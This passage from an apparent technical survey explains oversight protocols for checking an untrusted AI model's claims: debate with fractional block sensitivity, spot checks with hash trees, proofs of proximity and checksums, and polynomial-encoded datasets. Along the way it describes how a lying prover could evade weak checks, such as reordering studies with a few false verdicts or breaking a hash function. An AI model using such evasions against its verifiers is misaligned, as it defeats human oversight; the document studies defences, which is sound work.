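The value of ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she argues that a contract is bad because clause 212 is bad, and that the other clauses are good, the only sensitive block is clause 212, so ρ is 1 and Bob knows which clause to check. For parity, ρ equals the number of sub-claims whatever the answers are. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be ε-robust, which implies that ρ is at most 1/ε.

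### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues turn the dual program into instructions for Bob. Everyone agrees in advance on the aggregator, the depth h and a limit on ρ, such as 4.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the total weight exceeds the limit, her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.
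4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, choosing sub-claim i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After h levels, the expert answers the last claim. Alice wins if her answer matches, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

In the example with 66 papers, Bob picks each of the 66 with probability 1/66 and ignores the 33 that Alice says don't support the claim. He doesn't need to know which papers are sound.

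To see why this catches lies, suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is false and that she passes steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would give the true verdict, which differs from hers, so B is a sensitive block. The dual program therefore gives B a weight of at least 1, while the total weight is at most ρ. Bob picks a sub-claim from B with probability

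Σ_{i in B} t_i / Σ_j t_j ≥ 1/ρ,

and in that case Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level too. The same holds at every level, so with probability at least 1/ρ^h she reaches the expert with a false answer or loses earlier.

If ρ = 4 and h = 3, one run catches a lie with probability 1/64, so the judge has to repeat the debate. Repeating it 191 times gives a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. Each run ends with one question to the expert, so this takes 191 expert answers instead of the 970,299 at the bottom of the full tree. In general, about ρ^h runs give a reasonable chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues use O(ρ^h log n) runs to make the chance of missing it very small for a question of length n.

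As the tree gets deeper, the fraction of its questions that the expert must answer shrinks quickly, but the number of answers still grows quickly. With six levels, the full tree has about 9.4 × 10^11 questions at the bottom and ρ^h is 4,096, so a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 12,000 expert answers per output. That is far too many for most purposes, so the protocol needs shallow trees or values of ρ close to 1.

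Although the protocol requires Alice's argument to tolerate errors, it tolerates few errors in her answers. An honest Alice wins every run if she answers everything correctly, but a single wrong answer can make her lose one. If her answers to the last claims match the expert's 99% of the time, she wins all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. The judge could allow occasional losses, but an Alice who lies may lose as few as one run in 64, which is hard to distinguish from an error rate of one in 100.

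### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In this protocol, an honest Alice with a true claim wins whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob catches her with the stated probability by following the sampling rule, whatever she does. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to know how the other will play. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob needs depends on Alice's, so he has to learn a new one if training changes hers. Li and colleagues expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable in practice, but they report no experiments.

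The new guarantee also applies to every question, not just on average over many. If Alice is reliably wrong on one rare type of question, she loses those debates.

Bob's job is much easier than in either earlier protocol. In doubly-efficient debate he must find the false step, and in prover-estimator debate he must produce probabilities that Alice can't beat. In this protocol he only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims and solve the dual program, so a stronger Alice gains nothing from knowing more than he does. The dual program is simple for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims could have up to 2^99 sensitive blocks, so the debaters need a rule whose structure keeps the program easy to solve.

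Alice can no longer win with an obfuscated argument. Her 1,024 assertions have a ρ of 1,024, so Bob rejects the argument without looking for the error.

### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that ρ^h questions are necessary as well as sufficient, up to small factors. Their proof extends the argument about one changed answer that rules out few-query checks of parity. They give the checker the whole tree, with a different expert question at the end of each branch, and assume that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The checker is the judge and an honest Bob working together, and they ask m questions in total.

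For an expert whose answers make Alice's claim true, the checker asks each bottom question with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. R denotes the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one large aggregator. Suppose we pick a sensitive block of bottom questions at random, with probability proportional to its weight w_B for the whole tree. The blocks containing any given question have a total weight of at most 1, and all the blocks together have a total weight of R, so the chosen block contains that question with probability at most 1/R. On average, the checker therefore asks at most m/R questions from the chosen block, so this bound on the expected number of questions must hold for at least one specific block.

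If we reverse the expert's answers on that block, Alice's claim becomes false, but she can send the same messages as before. The checker can detect the change only if it asks a question from the block, which happens with probability at most m/R.

What remains is to show that R is at least ρ^h. Think of the probabilities that the checker asks each question as its attention. By the same averaging, some sensitive block of sub-claims at the top of the tree gets at most 1/ρ of that attention. Inside each of those sub-claims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/ρ of the attention that the sub-claim gets, and so on down the tree. Reversing the bottom questions selected in this way changes the verdict at the top, and together they get at most 1/ρ^h of the attention. A checker that errs with probability at most e on true claims and on false ones therefore needs

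m ≥ (1 − 2e)·ρ^h

questions. For ρ = 4, h = 3 and an error of 1/3, that is at least 22. The October protocol reaches this error with 70 runs, so it is within a factor of about three of the best possible.

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the theorem applies to each tree separately. But the theorem assumes a fixed tree in which the answer to any bottom question can change without affecting the others. Alice might find a less sensitive argument for the same claim, and experts' answers might constrain one another in ways that a checker could use.

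The 2026 bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate's single question to the expert, because the bound includes Bob's questions and that figure leaves them out. To find the false step in the tree with 99 sub-claims per split, Bob would need the answers to as many as 970,299 questions.

If Bob can predict the expert's answers accurately, the protocol with one human question takes far less human time than the October protocol, which asks 191, because even a million predictions take none. The October protocol is more useful if the tree is too large for Bob to go through, or if he can't predict the answers well enough to find the false one.

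### Arguments in which every step matters

Many good arguments have the highest possible sensitivity to errors. If a mathematical proof has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 1,000. Beth Barnes, who helped to describe the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, pointed out in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. In her view, the new protocol should not much change anyone's opinion of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty in 2020 was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both kinds doesn't do that.

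Li and colleagues answer that people should distrust an argument that depends on every step if each step rests on fuzzy human judgment. For example, if an expert is right 99% of the time on each of 99 independent questions, the chance that all the answers are right is only 37%, so even a complete check of an argument that needs all 99 claims to be true would often give the wrong verdict. If the argument instead needs only a majority, and 66 of 99 papers are in favour, scattered errors at that rate would practically never overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that scientists already test for such dependence by leaving single studies out of a meta-analysis to see whether the conclusion changes.

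For mathematics, the objection matters less than it seems to, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step without human judgment. It is much more serious for contracts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to motivate doubly-efficient debate, because stability excludes contracts in which one misplaced comma matters. Such a contract fails if one clause is bad, even though the lawyer's judgment may be fuzzy.

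Asking more experts doesn't solve this. If five lawyers vote on each of 1,000 clauses, each verdict becomes more reliable, but the claim that all clauses are good still fails if three votes on a single clause are wrong. The value of ρ rises from 1,000 to about 1,667. The 2025 post relied on this kind of redundancy, which works if errors are independent, to make arguments stable. But the protocol can't check that they are, and if they aren't, a false conclusion can look well supported. AISI considers it difficult to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent or come from the same source, and warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

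Even an argument built on a majority vote usually has a sensitive part. Someone has to judge whether a majority of these 99 papers would settle the question and whether the list is complete. If Alice could leave out papers that contradict her conclusion, it could be false even if all her answers were correct. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily recognise a valid split. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point of this kind, for example when a model explains what a question means before it presents evidence.

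The case for requiring error tolerance is therefore convincing for claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, such as what a field of research has found. The requirement does not help with tasks where every part has to be right. For those, Barnes suggests looking for a protocol that accepts a sensitive argument if the debaters would quickly recognise which part was false. Mathematicians can often recognise a false lemma this way, but nobody can do the same with the intervals in the factoring example. The October protocol does not use such knowledge, because Bob samples without judging the sub-claims. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

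## A single untrusted model and spot checks on robust computations, July 2026

In the October 2026 debate protocol, the second model has so little to do that a short program could replace it when the aggregator is as simple as a majority vote. Three months earlier, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues asked whether the verifier needs a second model. They wanted a relativizing proof that uses one prover and few oracle queries and doesn't assume any model is honest.

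Barbara and colleagues had shown that no such proof works for every computation, so Chen and colleagues restrict either the oracle or the computation. One of their protocols requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, which suits datasets. The other three allow any oracle, including a human expert, but require the computation to be robust.

### What ε-robust means

Suppose a circuit C asks the oracle ℓ questions in d successive levels, and someone tampers with the answers:

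1. They work out the first-level questions from the input, get the oracle's true answers, and change some of them.
2. They work out the second-level questions from the changed answers, get the true answers to those questions, and change some of these too.
3. They continue in this way through level d and then compute the output.

C is ε-robust if, for every input, the output stays correct whenever they make at most εℓ changes in total.

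The definition of robustness counts only the answers that are changed directly, not the later questions and answers that differ as a result. Suppose the first of 1,000 questions is whether Delaware or New York law governs a contract, and the other 999 ask about its clauses under that law. If the first answer is false, the other 999 questions will be different, but all of their answers will be true. This counts as one change, or 0.1% of the answers, so the computation is 0.001-robust only if the contract gets the same verdict under both laws. The count has to work this way because a spot check compares a recorded answer with the oracle's answer to the same recorded question, and here 999 of the 1,000 answers would match.

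When 66 of 99 papers support a claim, a majority vote gives the same result despite up to 16 wrong answers, but when only 50 do, one wrong answer can change it. Almost any rule has some inputs where this can happen, so few natural tasks are robust on every input. Guan and colleagues therefore define robustness for one input at a time. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, use an even weaker condition that applies only to false claims. Every run that appears to confirm a false claim must use wrong answers to at least a fraction ε of its questions. True claims need no condition because an honest prover passes the checks whether or not the computation is robust.

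The protocols don't test whether a false claim would be a near miss, so somebody still has to rule that out in advance. If 49 of 99 papers support a claim and the prover misreports one more, 20 random checks miss the misreported paper about 80% of the time. A designer can protect against this by building in a margin. If the circuit accepts only when at least 60 of the 99 answers are yes, a prover has to misreport at least 11 papers to fake a majority, and 20 checks miss all of them less than 10% of the time. However, the verifier then also rejects true claims that only 50 to 59 papers support.

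### Reasons to expect robustness from human judgment

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that changes when a few of their answers change wouldn't mean much. Designers may also be able to make many tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

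The first reason explains why we should want robust tasks, but it doesn't make a contract robust. The second reason helps less than it seems to, because redundancy protects against scattered mistakes by the experts but not against a prover that concentrates its false answers on one clause. If five lawyers vote on each of 1,000 clauses, changing three votes is still enough to hide a bad clause. The protocol below would therefore need about 5,000 queries, while one lawyer can check the whole contract with 1,000.

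Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theoretical model. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano already believed that many important decisions have no justification small enough or robust enough for this kind of check.

There is very little evidence about how robust real tasks are. Guan and colleagues measured robustness for circuits that show a digit classifier many random six-pixel views of an image and take a majority vote on which digit it is. The median circuit tolerated wrong answers to 30% to 32% of its questions. But they had chosen the 50 images because a small version of the circuit gave the right digit and tolerated wrong answers to at least an eighth of its questions. The result is therefore not evidence of how robust the circuits are on typical images, or of how robust legal or scientific tasks are.

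They also point out that their task doesn't need a prover. The verifier can predict the outcome of a majority vote by sampling the votes itself, with about as many queries as the protocol uses. A prover becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. It is harder to know whether those computations are robust than it is for examples like a majority vote, because one early answer can change everything after it.

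### Committing to all the answers before the checks

The most efficient of the three protocols for robust computations uses a hash tree, which commits the prover to a long list with one short string. The prover computes a fingerprint of each entry, typically 256 bits long. It then pairs neighbouring fingerprints, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. With eight entries, this takes three rounds.

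To reveal entry 5 later, the prover sends it with the fingerprint of entry 6, the joint fingerprint of entries 7 and 8, and the joint fingerprint of entries 1 to 4. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root it received at the start. The prover can't substitute a different entry 5 unless it finds two texts with the same fingerprint. For a list of a million entries, the prover sends only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, along with the entry it reveals.

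The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists all ℓ questions with their answers, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. It proves that it knows a list with this root that makes C accept. Each question on the list must be the one C would ask after the earlier answers, and the final output must be 1.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals those entries.
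4. The verifier puts each revealed question to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the listed one.

Step 2 uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol. That protocol can't handle oracles, but the list already contains an answer for every oracle gate, so the protocol only has to check an ordinary circuit. The verifier consults the oracle only in step 4.

This removes all three weaknesses of plain spot checks in the caffeine example. With the root, the model cannot give honest verdicts on the 30 studies the verifier asks about while using different verdicts in its statistics. Step 2 shows that the final figure follows from the listed verdicts, and that each later question is the right one given the earlier verdicts.

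The prover has to prove that it *knows* a list, not only that one exists. A root is far shorter than a list, so many lists have the same root, and a proof that one of them makes C accept would be almost useless. Kilian's protocol guarantees more, because one could in principle extract a specific list from any efficient prover that passes it. If the prover then revealed an entry that differs from that list, it would have found two texts with the same fingerprint.

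Suppose the claim is false and ε = 0.1. The extracted list makes C accept, so by robustness more than 10% of the answers in the list are wrong. The verifier makes 20 checks, and the probability that none of them finds a wrong answer is below 0.9^20, or about 0.12. With 44 checks it falls below 1%, and with 132 below one in a million. The soundness error in the theorem is 1/2, which leaves plenty of room for the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

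Robustness also makes it easier to accommodate an honest model that predicts the expert imperfectly. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, the output is still correct, but the model fails at least one of 20 checks about 18% of the time. A verifier could instead make 100 checks and allow up to four mismatches. The honest model would then fail about 0.3% of the time, while a false claim, with more than 10% of its answers wrong, would pass at most 2.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues analyse only the version that allows no mismatches, but the same reasoning applies here. The October debate protocol tolerates far fewer honest mistakes.

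The weak point is the assumption that the prover can't find two texts with the same fingerprint, since the prover may be better at cryptography than any person. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on such assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review in October 2026, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If the results hold, they also give a much faster way to solve the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures. Hash trees don't use elliptic curves, but a model that found a comparable weakness in a hash function could get a false claim past every check.

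### Checking without cryptography

The other two protocols have statistical soundness and rely on interactive proofs of proximity, which Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced in 2013. Because the verifier in such a proof reads only a few entries of a long list, it is required to reject the list only if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make the prover's claim about the list true.

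Robust computations fit this condition well. Suppose first that none of C's questions depends on an earlier answer. The contract and the lawyer then determine one true list of questions and answers. If the prover's claim is false, C doesn't accept the true list. Because C is robust, it also doesn't accept any list that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of the entries. The true list is therefore far from every list that C accepts, so the verifier in a proof of proximity must reject it.

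The verifier doesn't have the true list, however, and has to get its entries from the prover:

1. The prover and the verifier run the proof of proximity for the claim that the list makes C accept. Only at the end does the verifier name the entries it needs, of which there are about 1/ε.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.
3. The prover shows that these are the questions C asks at those positions. It uses the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum for ordinary circuits.

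If a prover with a false claim sends the true entries, the proof of proximity rejects with high probability. If it sends anything else, step 2 exposes a wrong answer and step 3 exposes a wrong question, such as an entry about clause 5 when the verifier asked for clause 212. The prover doesn't have to commit to its list, because it has no control over what the true list contains.

### Why adaptive queries need checksums

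Step 3 no longer works when later questions depend on earlier answers, because to show that a second-level question is the right one, the prover would have to prove something about a computation that itself queries the oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that adding a second proof of proximity, for the claim that the second-level questions follow from the first-level list, does not solve this. The step from first-level answers to second-level questions need not be robust, even if C as a whole is.

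Suppose the prover claims that most of the sound studies on caffeine find a benefit, when only 30% of them do. There are 10,000 first-level questions, each about whether one study is sound. Second-level question 500 is whether the 500th sound study finds a benefit. When the verifier asks for that entry, the prover can pretend that an earlier sound study is flawed, which moves the next sound study into place 500, and repeat this until a favourable study is there. This takes 2.3 false verdicts on average. If the verifier asks for 20 second-level entries, the prover needs about 47 false verdicts to put favourable studies in all 20 places.

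The expert then confirms all 20 answers, since those studies do find a benefit. The second proof of proximity doesn't help either. The 47 lies make up less than 0.5% of the first-level list, and with ε = 0.1, the proof need not reject a list that close to the true one. It guarantees only that the questions follow from *some* list near the true one, and the prover can choose that list after it learns what the verifier requests.

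The prover therefore has to commit to a list at the start. A hash tree would enforce this, but only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues instead use a checksum, a set of numbers computed from the list that distinguishes it from all similar lists.

For example, the checksum of ten yes-or-no answers could consist of the number of yes answers and the sum of their positions. If the true answers are yes at positions 2, 5 and 7, the checksum is (3, 14). Changing position 5 to no gives (2, 9), and changing position 4 to yes gives (4, 18). Each list that differs from the true one in at most one answer has a different checksum, so if a prover can lie at most once, its checksum reveals which lie it chose, if any. In general, about 2k numbers are enough for k lies.

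In the repaired protocol, the prover first sends a checksum for each level, and every proof of proximity must then also show that its lists match these checksums. Lists far from the truth fail the proof of proximity, and at most one list near the truth matches the checksum. This argument applies level by level, since the input determines the true first-level list, the accepted list near it determines the second-level questions, and so on. Each level is allowed a fraction ε/d of errors, so the total stays within what C tolerates.

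A checksum is much longer than a hash-tree root, which has 256 bits however many questions there are. With a million questions and ε = 0.1, the checksum has to distinguish lists with up to 100,000 changes, which takes about 200,000 numbers.

### The cost of each protocol

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of the cryptography. D is the depth of the circuit, n is the length of the input, and the two statistically sound protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ.

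| Protocol | Soundness | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, adaptive queries | computational, error 1/2 | 2/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Proof of proximity, non-adaptive queries | statistical | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums, d levels | statistical | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |

In the statistically sound protocols, fewer queries mean more work for the verifier. For a circuit with ℓ = 1,000,000 oracle gates and depth D = 100, the two main terms are as follows.

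| ε | Oracle queries, about 1/ε | Verifier's other work, about εℓD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 1%, so the verifier can choose any row up to the true robustness of the task. If each query takes an hour of a lawyer's time, the top row is clearly best, because a computer can do ten million simple steps in a fraction of a second. If the oracle is a dataset and a look-up takes about as much computation as any other step, the bottom row requires the least computation in total.

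In the top row, the verifier does ten steps of other work for every question in the computation. This saves the expert's time but may use more computing power than processing a million ready-made answers directly. The table also omits factors that make this worse. These are powers of logarithms, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The hash-tree protocol avoids this trade-off because its verifier, unlike those of the other two, does little work of any kind.

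All three protocols require more work from the verifier than doubly-efficient debate, where one query is enough however long the computation is, because they lack an honest second model. According to Guan and colleagues, nobody had implemented any of these protocols by October 2026, so there are no measured running times.

### Robustness and the sensitivity measure from debate

ε-robustness is a stricter condition than the limit on fractional block sensitivity, ρ, in the October debate protocol. Li and colleagues show in a footnote that it implies ρ is at most about 1/ε. In an ε-robust computation, every set of answers that can overturn the verdict contains more than εℓ of them. If each of the ℓ answers gets a weight of 1/(εℓ), every such set weighs more than 1, as the dual program requires, and the total weight is 1/ε.

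The reverse is not true. If a contract is bad only because of clause 212, ρ is 1, but changing the answer about that clause changes the verdict. The computation is therefore not robust, and checks spread evenly over the 1,000 clauses would probably miss that change.

Even for robust tasks, spreading the checks evenly takes more queries than debate. When Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, Bob samples only those 66 and finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or 26%. The single-model verifier samples all 99 and finds one with probability at least 17/99, or 17%. The gap grows with the depth of the argument. In a three-level tree in which every supported claim has 66 of 99 sub-claims in its favour, a liar has to change at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 answers at the bottom, or about 0.5%. To reduce the chance of missing the lie to 1/e², the hash-tree protocol needs 395 queries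 and the debate protocol needs about 117, one per run.

The bigger difference is how much must be written out before the check begins. In debate, Alice splits only the claim under dispute, so the tree grows as the debate proceeds and most of it is never written. Chen and colleagues need an explicit circuit for the entire task at the start, and their prover must supply an answer for every oracle gate in it. The October protocol can therefore handle a tree that is too large to write out, but the single-model protocols cannot.

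### Checks that the prover can't predict

In all three protocols, the verifier must keep secret which entries it will check until the prover has fixed its answers or sent its part of the proof. Goldwasser and Kalai's November 2026 version needs no back-and-forth between the two. The prover sends a single short proof, and the verifier uses a secret key to read a few entries that the prover can't identify. The verifier makes O(λ/ε) queries, where λ is the security parameter, often 128. The method works for computations with limited memory and relies on a cryptographic assumption called learning with errors.

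Robustness would not be enough if the key were public. Goldwasser and Kalai prove this for a majority vote over Q answers. Suppose every true answer is yes, and a verifier without secrets or random choices accepts after reading a few of them. If all the answers it didn't read were changed to no, it would still accept, because the answers it reads would be the same, although nearly all the answers would now be no. Their full proof also covers an oracle that is fixed before the protocol's public settings are chosen. It rules out every deterministic public verifier that makes far fewer than Q queries, unless those settings are about as long as the input.

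They also let the prover update its proof after every step, which would suit a model that works on a task for days. But a computation with a robust final output can have fragile intermediate states. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the final verdict tolerates 16 errors, but one wrong answer can change the running count halfway through from 33 to 34. The verifier can therefore trust the proof of the final verdict but not necessarily a proof of the running count.

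If the oracle signs its answers, these restrictions disappear. Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol for signed answers works for any computation, even one whose result a single answer can change, and its verifier makes no oracle queries. But signing doesn't reduce a human expert's work. The prover can predict a lawyer's verdict but can't forge the signature, so the lawyer has to judge and sign all 1,000 clauses. Signatures make more sense for a database, which can easily sign a million answers.

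They may also be the better choice for confidential material, because spot checks show the verifier some of the questions. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to prove that a drug candidate works without disclosing the molecule. A question about whether the molecule binds to its target contains the molecule's whole structure, so the first revealed entry would disclose it.

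### Tasks for which nobody can write the circuit

Chen and colleagues begin by asking how people can supervise a model on a task they understand poorly, but their protocols don't cover that case. Each protocol proves the statement C^O(x) = 1, and someone has to write C first, so the verifier must already know exactly how to do the task and lack only the time to do it.

For a contract, C might ask about each clause and each pair of clauses. If the contract had no termination clause, a lawyer reading the whole document would notice, but these questions would not reveal it. The protocol would correctly establish that a bad contract passes the checklist. Even more things could be wrong with a research project, and many of them become clear only once the work is under way.

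The model could write the procedure itself, as Alice does when she proposes a plan for a meta-analysis in doubly-efficient debate. But then the result depends on one judgment, whether the procedure is right, so the computation is no longer robust. If that judgment were one entry in a list of a million, 20 random checks would include it 0.002% of the time. The verifier can avoid this by always asking the expert about the procedure, which takes one more query and works as long as the expert can judge the procedure as a whole. If the procedure is as long as a book, the expert again has to read a long document in which any line might be wrong.

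Some models may have only patterns learned from a great deal of data, with no procedure to write down. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with finding other usable kinds of oracle, such as ones that a simple machine-learning model could learn. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to handle decisions that no small or robust argument can justify. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or grounds to trust what a model has learned without checking each decision.

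## A dataset as the oracle: polynomial encodings and web search

The protocols for robust computations work with any oracle, but they can't check a claim that one wrong answer from the oracle would overturn. Chen and colleagues remove this restriction when the oracle is a dataset encoded as a polynomial. Their fourth protocol checks a computation of any length with a single question. But the answer generally depends on every entry in the dataset, so the protocol saves much less work than one might expect from a single question.

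### Turning a table into a polynomial

Suppose a table records whether each of four web pages mentions a certain drug. The pages are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and all except page 01 mention the drug. A low-degree extension of the table is a polynomial that agrees with the table at these four points and is also defined everywhere else. To build one, we give each entry a weight that equals 1 at that entry and 0 at the other three.

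| Page | Table entry | Weight at (x₁, x₂) | Weight at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 8 |
| 01 | 0 | (1 − x₁)x₂ | −10 |
| 10 | 1 | x₁(1 − x₂) | −12 |
| 11 | 1 | x₁x₂ | 15 |

Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results gives

A(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + x₁(1 − x₂) + x₁x₂ = 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂.

At (0, 1) the value is 0, as in the table. The point (3, 5) is not in the table, and the value there is 8 − 12 + 15 = 11.

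If page 01 also mentioned the drug, the value at (3, 5) would be 1 instead of 11. Modulo 101, this change alters the polynomial everywhere except at the 201 of 10,201 points (just under 2%) where (1 − x₁)x₂ is 0. In general, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most k agree on at most a fraction k/p of all points modulo a prime p; here the bound is 2/101. A table with a million entries needs 20 variables, so its extension has total degree at most 20. With a prime near 2^127, changing a single entry changes the extension at practically every point.

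### Classical proofs with an encoded oracle

The proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't work when the oracle is a lawyer, because the sum-check verifier needs the oracle's value at a random point such as (37, 5, 20), and a lawyer can't provide it. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, showed that the rest of the proof still works for computations with oracle gates if the verifier can query a low-degree polynomial extension of the oracle at that point.

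Aaronson and Wigderson say that a theorem of the form "every problem in class C is also in class D" algebrizes if it remains true when the machines for C can query any table and the machines for D can query any low-degree extension of that table. The theorem that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof algebrizes. In this case, the verifier can query the extension, but the PSPACE computation can query only the table. Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove the theorem if both could query the extension.

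The result also covers only the encoded part of the oracle. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) applies it to one part of a larger oracle and leaves open whether it holds for the whole. A task that needs both a dataset and a lawyer has the same problem, because nobody can encode the lawyer's answers.

### Testing every answer with one question

Unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, the protocol of Chen and colleagues has an honest prover that needs only polynomial time:

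1. The model runs the computation and records its S questions and their answers. It finds a polynomial G that passes through the questions, so G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It also computes F(z) = A(G(z)), so F(1) is the first answer and F(2) the second.
2. It commits to G and F by sending a short string for each that fixes the whole polynomial.
3. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows the two polynomials, and that the computation accepts when question i is G(i) and its answer is F(i).
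4. The verifier picks a random number u. The model sends G(u) and F(u) and proves that they match the commitments.
5. The verifier asks the oracle for its value at G(u) and accepts if it equals F(u).

Suppose the computation queries page 01 and then page 10. The model can use G(z) = (z − 1, 2 − z), which gives F(z) = −z² + 4z − 3. The two answers are F(1) = 0 and F(2) = 1. If the verifier picks u = 10, the model sends the point G(10) = (9, −8) and the value F(10) = −63. The oracle computes 1 + 8 − 72 = −63 at that point, so the verifier accepts.

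Now suppose the model's output falsely states that page 01 mentions the drug. The polynomial it supplies must then equal 1 at both z = 1 and z = 2, such as the constant 1. That constant agrees with the true F only at z = 2, so modulo 101 the verifier misses the false statement with probability 1/101.

In general, if the claim is false, at least one committed answer must be wrong, because the computation would not accept with correct answers to all its questions. The committed F therefore differs from A(G(z)). If the extension has degree d, both polynomials have degree at most S·d, so they agree on at most S·d points. With at least 2^λ possible values of u,

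probability of missing the lie ≤ S·d / 2^λ.

For a million questions to a table of 2^50 bits (about 140 terabytes), d is 50. With λ = 128, the bound is about 10^−31.

This bound assumes that the model can't change the polynomials after it receives u. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use a commitment scheme from 2024 whose security rests on the short integer solution problem (SIS). Given a long list of random vectors modulo a large number, the task is to multiply them by small whole numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. Linear algebra solves this quickly if the multipliers can be large, but nobody knows a fast method for small ones. Soundness is therefore only computational, as in the hash-tree protocol.

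Chen and colleagues write each question as a single number. This works poorly for large tables because a polynomial in one variable can equal 0 at most as many times as its degree, so a million-entry table that is half zeros would need a degree of at least half a million. In the 20-variable extension, a question is a point with 20 coordinates and G is a list of 20 polynomials, one per coordinate. The rest of the argument stays the same.

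### Who computes the answer?

The point G(u) is almost never an entry in the dataset, so someone has to compute the extension there rather than look it up. That generally requires every entry, as it did with the lawyer's eight clauses. It counts as one query in the theorem because Chen and colleagues assume the oracle can give the extension's value at any point.

The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the table. For 2^50 bits, a processor that does a billion steps per second needs about 13 days, and a thousand such processors need about 19 minutes. Storing all the values in advance is impossible, because even a 20-variable polynomial modulo 101 has about 10^40 points. A server also can't compute the value at one secret point in advance, because the point depends on both u and the model's choice of G.

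A trusted server that holds the dataset could instead make the million look-ups itself, in about a billionth as many steps. The one-query protocol therefore reduces trusted work only if the computation makes more look-ups than the table has entries (for example, a trillion look-ups in a table of a million entries), or if many checks share the work.

Sharing work across many checks is easier with the one-variable encoding. *Interactive Proofs for Batch Polynomial Evaluation* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues) considers a verifier that needs the values of a polynomial of degree d at m points. The best known method for computing them takes on the order of (m + d)·log²(m + d) steps. With one message from an untrusted prover, the verifier needs only about m + d. A server with this help could answer a million checks with little more work than one pass over a large dataset, but it would still have to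 make that pass.

To construct F, the honest model must also evaluate the extension at up to S·d points, or 50 million in the example with 2^50 bits. Computing these values separately would take more than 5 × 10^22 steps in total. The protocol is doubly efficient only if each evaluation counts as a single step.

If a trusted party read the dataset once and published a commitment to its extension, later checks would not need a trusted server. Anyone could supply the extension's value at G(u) with a short proof that it matches the commitment, though they would still have to compute the value from the whole table.

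However, once a trusted party has read the whole dataset, a hash tree can replace the polynomial and is simpler. Suppose the party publishes the root of a tree over a billion pages. A model that used 10,000 of them can prove, inside Kilian's protocol, that each page belongs to the tree. The proof uses about 30 fingerprints per page, or 300,000 in total, and the verifier doesn't have to query the dataset. For ordinary look-ups in a fixed dataset, this seems more practical than the polynomial. Both methods need a new published commitment whenever the dataset changes, and the web changes constantly.

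### Checking claims with a few web searches

Current fact-checking systems split an answer into short claims, search the web for evidence, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. They use neither encodings nor commitments. One of them, SAFE, makes up to five searches and eight language model calls per claim, and its searches for related claims often return the same pages.

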